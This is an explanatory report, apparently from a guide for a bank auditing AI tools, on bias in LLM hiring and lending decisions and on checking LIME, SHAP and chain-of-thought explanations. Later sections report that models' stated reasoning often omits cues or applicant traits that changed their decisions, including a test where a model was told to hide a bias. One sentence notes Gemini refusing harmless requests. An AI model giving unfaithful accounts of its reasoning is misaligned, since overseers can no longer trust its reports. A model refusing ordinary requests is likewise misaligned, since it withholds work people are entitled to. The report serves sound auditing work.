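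Even the wording of a CV can preserve a gap in salary estimates. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, keeping the work history, education and skills identical. They had five models, most of them older, estimate a salary in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior one with fairness training. In both roles, every model's average estimate was higher for the male version, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent.

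These versions differed in gender markers (name, title and pronouns), but also in descriptions such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. To separate the effect of the markers from that of the wording, Keita and colleagues swapped them on 300 CVs and tested four of the models. In the ordinary recruiter role, three models estimated pay $911 to $1,208 higher for male markers when the wording was the same. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all four, by $824 to $2,059. In the three models where the markers had a clear effect, they explained 32 to 59 per cent of the gap, so removing them would have left much of it. An employer could object that "technical lead" is relevant to pay, and deleting everything that correlates with gender would also delete some useful information.

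In the same study, the gap was larger in eight of the ten combinations of model and role when the prompt asked for a salary "based on the name only" but still supplied the whole CV. This shows that drawing attention to a cue can increase its effect, although the prompt was not an anti-bias instruction.

### Dialect prejudice

A name filter also leaves an applicant's dialect unchanged. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported that language models judged writers of African American English negatively even when the text did not mention race. The models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named them as a group. This contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. A developer who tested only what these models wrote about race would have concluded that the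 training had worked.

Later models have not solved the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. Every model rated text in African American English as less professional than equivalent text in standard English, and rated its writer as less educated. All 19 also rated the writer as less hireable, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

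Training may contribute to this. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, filters remove much of the dialect from training data, and the models that score answers during training often score standard English higher. Further training can help, but only partly. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, trained models to treat matched posts in the two dialects alike. This reduced the average gap for some traits when the model judged one post at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently when it compared two posts directly. A recruiter who asks a model to choose between applicants is asking for a direct comparison, so the vendor's test should include such comparisons.

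### Which group the bias favours

A correction for bias can also go too far. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launch. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reported complaints about images that showed historical figures as the wrong race, which critics including Elon Musk called "woke". Google acknowledged in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) that some images were inaccurate or offensive. It had tuned Gemini to show a wide range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", as quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. Varied pictures make sense for a request to draw "a doctor", but not for one about a particular historical group. The model had also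 become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

In hiring, the direction of bias has changed between generations of models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models with more than 24,000 matched pairs each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. Models from 2024 onwards either showed no racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points. They also either showed no gender gap or favoured women. OpenAI's 2026 model had no racial gap, so racial parity on this test is possible.

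Newer models do not favour women in every task, however, as a comparison of the studies above shows:

| Study | What the models decided | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Whether to interview, with realistic prompts | Black candidates and women |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Score out of ten, Japanese CVs | Women |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Whether to hire | Women |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Pay offer | Men, in most models |
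| Tan, Khoo and colleagues | Score and shortlist, Singapore CVs without names | Chinese and Caucasian men |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Men |

Gerszberg and colleagues used the same CVs for both results, so changing the question alone can reverse the direction of the bias. The wording of the job advertisement can also affect scores. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), assertive wording lowered women's scores across six open-weight models, and wording that emphasised cooperation partly reversed this.

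A vendor who looks only for discrimination against women could therefore miss a gap in their favour, or widen it by raising women's scores further. The bank should test for gaps in both directions on each decision it plans to hand over to a model, because an advantage at the interview stage does not make up for a lower pay offer.

### Further training and spillover

Developers train models to behave acceptably before releasing them, a process called alignment. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) examined 29 models and found that they favoured women and Black job candidates but penalised disabled ones. It traced part of the pattern to alignment, which had shifted the models' internal representations of gender and race towards higher odds of hiring and their representation of disability towards lower odds.

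Spillover occurs when an attempt to remove one bias changes another. Amsterdam's welfare model had a similar problem: the gap for parents grew after a correction for nationality. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) looked for spillover in ten language models that are small by current standards, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They tried four methods: an instruction, edits to the activations at one layer, edits at five layers, and a small change to the weights. They used each method to target bias about race, gender, religion or profession, for a total of 160 experiments, and measured all four biases each time.

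The benchmark, StereoSet, gives a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and something unrelated. One score records how often the model finds either of the first two more likely than the unrelated one, which is a check that it still makes sense. The stereotype score records how often it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, and 50 per cent is ideal. The combined score is:

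combined score = sense score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

A model with a sense score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40 / 50, or 72. If an edit brings the stereotype score to 50 but reduces the sense score to 70, the overall score falls to 70, even though the model has become less biased.

The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6 per cent of experiments. It got significantly worse in 31.5 per cent of the checks on other biases, but that figure includes general damage as well as increased bias, because the combined score also falls when a model makes less sense. The targeted stereotype score alone fell most often with the change to the weights (72.5 per cent of runs), followed by the instruction (45.0), editing five layers (42.5) and editing one layer (35.0). StereoSet has known faults, and only 78 of its items in this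 study concerned religion.

Editing did much worse here than in the hiring tests. The models were smaller, and the task and the edits were different. Chand and colleagues removed the bias direction completely in the last few layers, while Karvonen and Marks moved activations to a midpoint in every layer, partly because complete removal had badly damaged the Gemma-3 models. The success of the midpoint edit is therefore weak evidence for other methods that vendors describe in similar terms. Karvonen and Marks also measured only race and gender, so they did not test whether the edit affected older or disabled candidates.

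Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found that further training on questions about gender also affected models' answers about other characteristics. They used direct preference optimisation to train Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,847 questions about gender, then tested the models on questions about nine characteristics. Only half of the test questions gave enough information to answer, so the right answer to the rest was "unknown".

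Average accuracy rose by 14.5, 7.6 and 3.7 points in the three models, and overall accuracy improved for every characteristic. But on questions about physical appearance that didn't give enough information to answer, accuracy fell by 11.0, 14.3 and 2.4 points. Llama's accuracy also fell on such questions about sexual orientation (by 5.6 points) and disability (by 4.0 points). These losses didn't show in the overall averages because accuracy on the answerable questions rose by more.

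One possible explanation is that the training made the models more likely to name a person. Consistent with this, accuracy on answerable questions about physical appearance rose by 25.1, 20.3 and 8.8 points. The accuracy figures do not show whether the new wrong answers followed stereotypes or went against them. Either would be a problem for a recruiter if the model had started drawing conclusions about applicants without evidence.

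The bank should therefore ask for results on characteristics the vendor did not target, with separate figures for cases where the CV does not settle the question. Testing more characteristics raises the risk of a false alarm. With nine independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one will look significant even if nothing has changed. The bank can check any worrying result on new CVs before it rejects the tool.

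## Checking whether an explanation matches the model

The bank's vendor also promises to explain its systems' decisions, often with a feature attribution from LIME or SHAP. The bank can check these explanations without waiting to see who repays, because it only needs to know what the model did and can run the model on as many invented applicants as it likes. Working out what the numbers in an explanation mean is harder.

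### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME explains a decision by fitting a simple model around it. It makes many altered copies of an application, runs each through the bank's model, and fits a linear formula to the results. Copies that resemble the original count for more:

weight of a copy = exp(−distance² / width²)

The coefficients of the formula are the explanation. A penalty for complexity keeps the formula short.

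The width can change the explanation. Suppose the score rises by one point for every £1,000 of income up to £40,000 and then stays level. For an applicant who earns £42,000, a narrow width gives income a coefficient of about zero, while a wide one gives it a positive coefficient. Each coefficient is accurate for the range of incomes it covers. LIME also picks its copies at random, so two runs can give different explanations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME in its own comparison, and notes that LIME users must choose how many inputs the formula may include.

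SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a 1953 method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. It starts from the model's average output, adds the applicant's inputs one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. An input's credit is its average change over all possible orders:

credit of input i = (1 / M!) × sum over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

M is the number of inputs, M! is the number of ways to order them, and S is the set of inputs that come before input i in a given order. The function v gives the model's expected output when only the inputs in brackets are known. Twenty inputs can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so the software uses samples or shortcuts.

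A model needs a value for every input, so SHAP has to fill in the unknown ones. It can draw them from the whole population, which breaks any correlation between known and unknown inputs, or from people who share the applicant's known inputs, which keeps the correlation.

### Two correct answers about race

Suppose a bank's model uses only postcode, coded 0 or 1, and outputs that code. Half the applicants have each code, and race, also coded 0 or 1, always matches postcode. The bank asks for an explanation of the output for a person coded 1, and includes race in the list of inputs. The average output is 0.5 and this person's is 1, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 among the listed inputs.

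| What is known | Expected output, correlation broken | Expected output, correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | 1 | 1 |
| Race | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If SHAP breaks the correlation between race and postcode, adding the person's race never changes the expected prediction, so postcode gets a credit of 0.5 and race gets 0. If SHAP keeps the correlation, whichever input is added first gets the full 0.5 and the second gets 0. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets an average credit of 0.25.

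Both answers are correct. The first version shows which inputs the model's formula uses, while the second shows which facts about a person help predict the model's output.

Neither version shows whether the model discriminates. If an output of 1 means refusal, the bank refuses everyone of one race and nobody of the other, yet the first version attributes none of the output to race. The second version attributes 0.25 each to race and postcode, but it would do the same if the model used race and ignored postcode. To judge discrimination, the bank has to compare selection rates between the races and then ask whether it has a good enough reason to use postcode.

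Something similar happened with real data when *FairLint-DL* (2026) trained a neural network on Adult, a standard set of census records. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the impact ratio between racial groups was 0.564, far below the usual warning level of 0.8. Other inputs probably acted as proxies for race.

Researchers disagree about which version to use. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses an example much like the one above to argue that keeping the correlation can mislead. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a simple model on peer-to-peer loans, ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP credit under each version, and set the top-ranked inputs to their average values, one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster with the version that broke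 the correlation, because the other version gave credit to inputs the model hardly used. But the version that kept the correlation found more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated response to a drug.

Breaking the correlation also creates a problem, because the software then runs the model on people who could not exist, such as someone living in a postcode where nobody of their race lives. The model's output for such people may be meaningless, because it learned nothing about them in training.

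Even routine data preparation can change an explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that grouping ages into ranges can make age look more or less important. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A vendor should at least be able to say which version of SHAP it uses, what it compares each applicant with, and how it prepared the inputs.

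### Deleting inputs

A common test of faithfulness is to delete the inputs listed in an explanation and see whether the score changes. Another is to keep only those inputs and see whether the score stays the same. The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model starts at 50 points, adds 30 if an applicant has either a good income or good savings, and adds 10 for low debts. An applicant with all three scores 90. Suppose one explanation of her score lists only income and another lists only low debts. The deletion test favors the low-debts explanation, because deleting low debts lowers her score to 80, while deleting income leaves it at 90 because she still has good savings. The second test favors the income explanation, because keeping only income gives 80, which is closer to 90 than the 60 she gets from low debts alone.

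| Input named | Score if the bank keeps only that input | Score if the bank deletes only that input |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 90 |
| Low debts | 60 | 80 |

Income ranks higher on the first test because it preserves more of the score. Low debts rank higher on the second because savings compensate for missing income, but nothing compensates when low debts are missing.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and that a third common test can disagree with both. The third test, called infidelity, changes some inputs and compares the change in score that the credits predict with the actual change:

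infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

In the example, the exact Shapley credits are 15 for income, 15 for savings and 10 for debts. Based on these credits, deleting income should lower the score by 15 points, but it actually leaves the score unchanged. Deleting both income and savings should lower it by 30 points, and it does. So even a perfectly calculated SHAP explanation can do badly on this test, depending on which deletions the tester tries.

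Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is not enough, because a list of important inputs doesn't specify in what sense they are important. The relevant sense depends on how the explanation will be used. A bank that may lose access to a data source needs to know what happens when that input disappears, while a bank that wants to collect less data needs to know whether a few inputs are enough. A vendor who reports a high faithfulness score should name the test and explain why it suits the bank's purpose.

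Deletion also has technical problems. The model may react to how unusual an incomplete application looks instead of to the lost information. Deleting the inputs from all the records and retraining can address this, but the test then examines a different model. Such a test may also distinguish poorly between attribution methods. When *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tried it on real tabular data, the methods' results fell within about 1.7 per cent of each other. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that deletion tests can unfairly penalise some methods, because the amount of information removed depends on how a method spreads its scores.

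### Comparing explanations with known answers

A tester can avoid some of these problems by building a case where the right answer is known. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, did this for tables, images and time series. For the tables, they generated about 4 million records with three inputs, each taking evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and trained a neural network on them. To find an input's true importance in one record, they lowered it by one step and measured the change in the network's output. Every altered record was still an ordinary one, so the network never received impossible data.

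They tested nine widely used methods across the three kinds of data, including LIME and a version of SHAP, and report "significant limitations in current techniques". The result suggests that these methods should be checked before use, but it also depends on how they define a match. For tables, they measure the effect of a small change, while SHAP compares a case with a baseline that may be far from it. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from this difference.

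*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's credits for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of artificially changing those features. The credits were only weakly related to the size of the effects, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two sets of tests, and had no significant relationship with their direction. In one set, the weights of a simple linear model tracked direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

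Researchers can also write a small program and convert it directly into a model's weights, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes. They then know exactly how the model works. But a tool that explains a toy model correctly may still fail on a large one.

### Randomising the model

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the model. In one test, they replaced the model's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new model, which could only memorise the shuffled labels.

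Two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the model the researchers randomised. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel, passed both tests, as did GradCAM.

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the picture. After randomisation, its maps still showed the outline of a bird, so someone judging them by eye could have missed that the signs had changed. Parts of the picture that had counted for the prediction could now count against it.

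*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in response that the results depend on the task and the data. Guided BackProp passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. A failure is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing isn't strong evidence in a method's favour either, since even a tool that turned the model's weights into meaningless colours would produce different output when the weights changed. But the test is easy to run and also works for tabular data. If a vendor's explanations stay the same after the model is retrained on shuffled repayment records, they cannot be describing what the model learned about repayment.

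### When explanations disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often encountered such differences. To identify them, most compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the decision.

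The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP. On a neural network trained on COMPAS records with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods agreed somewhat more on which five inputs mattered most, but any two lists of five from seven must share at least three. They generally disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 inputs. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90, when both worked with the same large patches of the picture.

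Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong, as in the postcode example, and similar methods can agree but both be wrong because they share a fault. When explanations disagree, though, a vendor can choose which one to present. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 86 per cent of responses showed that practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict. A bank should have the vendor commit to a method before seeing any explanations.

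Retraining a model can also change its explanations, even when the explanation method stays the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A stable ranking stays the same after retraining, and a complete one ranks every pair of inputs. They checked the proof with the software Lean.

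Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information. Two training runs may produce equally good models, one relying more on income and the other on the ratio. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, so it isn't stable. A stable ranking has to be wrong about one of the models or declare a tie, which would make it incomplete.

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings of input importance in 68 per cent. When two inputs are interchangeable, their order flips half the time. Averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models, and reporting a tie when inputs could not be separated, cut the flips to below 1 per cent.

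The result matters less to a refused applicant, who wants to know about the one model that refused her, because a ranking can still be faithful to that model. But it matters a great deal to an auditor who uses SHAP to look for proxies. If postcode and income are strongly correlated, whether postcode ranks near the top may depend on the random numbers used in training. The auditor should repeat the analysis on several retrained models before drawing conclusions about the bank's lending.

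### What an attribution cannot reveal

It is natural to read a positive credit for income as a sign that a higher income would raise the score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this inference can be no better than a guess. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness means that the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline group.
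- Linearity means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each input, an input's credit depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around the case in question, and the baseline must include values outside the small range the user cares about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not.

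Now take two possible behaviours within the range, such as a score that rises with income and a score that falls. For any rule that tries to tell them apart from the attribution alone:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's chance of recognising a falling score, and specificity is its chance of recognising a rising one, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. A rule with 90 per cent sensitivity can have at most 10 per cent specificity, which is no better than ignoring the explanation and guessing "falling" nine times out of ten.

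Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone. Completeness requires the credits for all inputs to add up to the applicant's score minus the average score, so income gets the whole difference. If an applicant earns £30,000 and scores 60, and the average is 50, income gets a credit of 10. The credit could be 10 whether the score rises or falls with income at £30,000, because the model's outputs at other incomes can bring the average to 50 either way.

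The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions fail in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. SHAP's success on the peer-to-peer loans is consistent with these results, because that model was linear in the log odds of default and the theorem therefore didn't apply to it.

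The bank can check more directly by changing the input and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, for a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether it was sensitive to small changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms and more than a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. A loan model can do that many runs quickly. Any statement such as "a higher income would have helped" should come from this kind of test.

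An attribution also cannot certify that a model is fair, because developers can make a discriminatory model's explanations look unbiased. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) state that for any explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, two models can have identical explanations even though only one reasons in the same way about both groups. The survey calls a passed audit a "lower bound" on fairness, but its own proposition contradicts this, because the unfair model passes too. Suspicious explanations are still worth investigating, but finding none is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

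Popoola and Sheppard also cite evidence that explanations tend to be worse for minorities. The training data may include few people like them, which makes a simple approximation of the model less accurate for them. The bank should therefore ask for faithfulness results for each group as well as the average.

### Attributions as a tool for finding faults

Defenders of attribution methods can point to their use in development. In a well-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image model recognised wolves by the snow in the background. A developer who sees this can test the model on pictures of wolves without snow, so for this purpose the explanation only has to suggest what to check.

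But a developer may not notice a fault that she isn't already looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted faults in image models. For example, they added a hospital's tag to X-rays of young children's hands, so that the model learned to judge age by the tag. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the planted signal to other images changed its answer to the one it had learned to link with that signal more than 85 per cent of the time.

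When the pictures contained the tag, the attribution methods could show that the model relied on it. They did worse with a blurred background, which is harder to see. When the pictures did not contain the planted signal, the explanations gave no conclusive sign that anything was wrong. The methods also raised false alarms by highlighting the signal in models that did not use it. The study did not include LIME or SHAP. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded to the study with a different way of measuring success, and argued that some explanations may help reveal unknown faults.

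A bank could run its own version of this experiment. The vendor would train a copy of the loan model with a hidden fault, such as a strong reliance on the branch that took the application. Staff who did not know about the fault would use the explainability tool to check the model for faults. They would also examine a copy without the fault to see how often they raise false alarms.

### Models simple enough to read

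The readable models that Rudin recommends would need none of these checks. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, says that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and choosing advertisements, where an occasional mistake matters little. For high-stakes decisions, it advises aiming for a readable model that is as accurate as the black box, which most developers never attempt.

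The case for readable models is stronger for loan records than for photographs or free text, which do not come in meaningful columns. To find out whether a readable model is accurate enough for its own data, the bank can have someone build the best one they can and compare it with the vendor's on records that were not used to build either model. If the difference in accuracy is negligible, the bank gains little by using the complicated model, whose explanations are hard to verify.

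A readable model can still be unfair. The postcode model in the example above is fully readable, yet it separates applicants completely by race. Amsterdam's welfare model was readable too, and that did not prevent the gaps in its pilot. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly readable models made people worse at spotting a model's mistakes.

Correlated inputs can make a formula misleading too. Lasso, a popular way to build short formulas, tends to keep one of two correlated inputs and drop the other. If a bank's formula includes income but not the debt ratio, a reader might conclude that debt has nothing to do with repayment. The formula would show exactly how the bank scores people, but retraining could replace income with the debt ratio with almost no effect on accuracy.

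## Checking a language model's account of itself

The bank's hiring model also outputs a plain-English explanation with each decision. One explanation might be that an applicant has led a team but should not get an interview because they have never worked in lending. The explanation is itself an output of the model, so an auditor still has to check whether it describes what produced the decision.

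### Why the reasoning may leave out the cause

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It chooses each one based on all the text before it, including the bank's instructions, the CV and any reasoning it has already written. Both the reasoning and the applicant's name can therefore influence the choice of "no interview". The name can affect the decision directly, without appearing in the reasoning. It can also shape the reasoning, for example by leading the model to stress one applicant's missing experience and play down another's.

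Ordinary training does not require the model to disclose this. Developers mostly reward correct answers and text that people rate highly, so reasoning that omits an influence can earn as much reward as reasoning that mentions it. Many researchers still treat stated reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used stated reasoning, technically called chain of thought (CoT), and estimated that 244 presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did.

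### Planting a cue

The usual test goes back to a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that should not matter, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the professor. Turpin and colleagues found that such cues systematically shifted answers, but the reasoning never mentioned the cues. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this rules out the simplest picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

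Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so long, detailed reasoning is not necessarily faithful.

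Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The rate at which models acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not reliably acknowledge it more often. The results depended heavily on how the reasoning was judged. In one method, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning relied on the cue. The other method counted any reasoning that contained certain keywords as acknowledgement and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

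| Cue suggesting a wrong answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

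The gap for the professor's opinion can arise when a model writes that the professor favours B and that it will work the problem out independently, then arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge may not. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. A vendor that quotes a single faithfulness rate should therefore say which cues it used and how it judged the answers.

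A bank that keeps only a model's final justification, and not the reasoning before it, could lose the most useful evidence. In a rougher check based only on keywords, the cue appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93 per cent of the reasoning and none of the final answers.

Chance can distort these rates in the other direction. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a model may give different answers and explanations to the same question on different runs. Young's models switched to the suggested answer in about a third of the runs with a written cue. If 10 per cent of answers would have changed anyway, spread evenly over the three other options, about 3 per cent of runs would match the cue by luck. In those runs, about a tenth of the apparent cases, the cue would not have caused the switch,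 so the explanation would not need to mention it. Young used settings that reduce such variation, but a careful tester would also repeat the unchanged question to measure it.

Planted cues are becoming less useful because newer models follow them less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used no planted cues and looked for inconsistencies on ordinary benchmarks, such as a model that answers "yes" to two contradictory questions and justifies each answer differently. Models trained to reason did better but still produced unfaithful reasoning. In November 2026, no leading developer was reporting a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for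 Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI published some results but measured different things, and Google DeepMind did not report such results systematically in its safety reports.

### Decisions that turn on race, sex or religion

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied the logic of the tests that plant hints in exam questions to decisions about hiring, lending and university admissions. A language model first reads 30 applications and suggests characteristics that might affect decisions, such as sex, religion or writing style. Software then produces two versions of each application that differ in one characteristic, and the model under test decides on both. If the decisions shift in one direction by more than chance would explain, another model reads the reasoning for the pairs where the decision changed. The researchers call the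 bias unverbalised if the reasoning cites the characteristic in no more than 30 per cent of those cases.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one, giving the debt-to-income ratio as too serious a concern, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, so an auditor who reads one file at a time would probably find nothing wrong.

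Such biases were common across the seven models studied. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with names associated with Black Americans, mostly by 3 to 5 points. Karvonen and Marks found hiring biases in the same directions using the same CVs. In lending, five models favoured women by about 1.5 to 3 points. Two of Google's Gemma models also approved formally written loan applications 3 to 4 points more often, without giving the formal style as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which of these influences are unfair.

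Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related characteristic in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In loan cases, Grok sometimes stated that an applicant's background was irrelevant to the decision. The method counts even this as citing the characteristic, so a model can have few unverbalised biases and still treat groups differently. A bank can check such a statement by changing the applicant's name and running the application again.

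To see how much the method misses, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain characteristics and hide that it was doing so. The method caught 34 of 40 such biases. Its weak point is that altering an application may change more than intended. A quality check removed 42 per cent of the candidate characteristics for this reason, but some flawed ones may have remained. The loan applications were also synthetic.

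In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real American mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a second version of each, keeping the applicant's finances the same but using neighbourhood data from a mostly white area with a similar income level in the same city region. Four small open models then approved or refused each version and chose their reasons from the nine standard codes that American lenders report.

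Three of the four models refused the minority-area version significantly more often, by as much as 20.6 percentage points for Hispanic areas in New York. The stated reasons also differed, even when a model refused both versions. The only direct information about collateral was the ratio of the loan to the property's value, which was the same in both versions, yet Llama 3.1 8B cited collateral in 39.7 per cent of refusals for Hispanic areas in New York and 25.4 per cent for the matching white areas. Although the applications contained no credit history, a version of Llama adapted for finance cited it in 52.6 per cent of refusals for Black areas in Georgia and 45.9 per cent for the white ones.

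The fourth model, Mistral 7B, refused the two versions at nearly the same rate, so an audit of its decisions alone would have found little. But it gave "other" as the reason for 51.3 per cent of refusals for Hispanic areas in New York, compared with 7.7 per cent for white areas. When the prompt told the models to be fair and cited anti-discrimination law, the number of combinations of model, state and group with a significant excess of "other" for minority areas rose from 20 to 35 out of 60.

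These results probably overstate what a bank would see with a full loan file. The models did not receive credit scores or savings, so they may have relied more on the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues also gave them the instructions in a format they were not trained on. A bank can run the same comparison on its own model with complete applications.

### When the reasoning is more reliable

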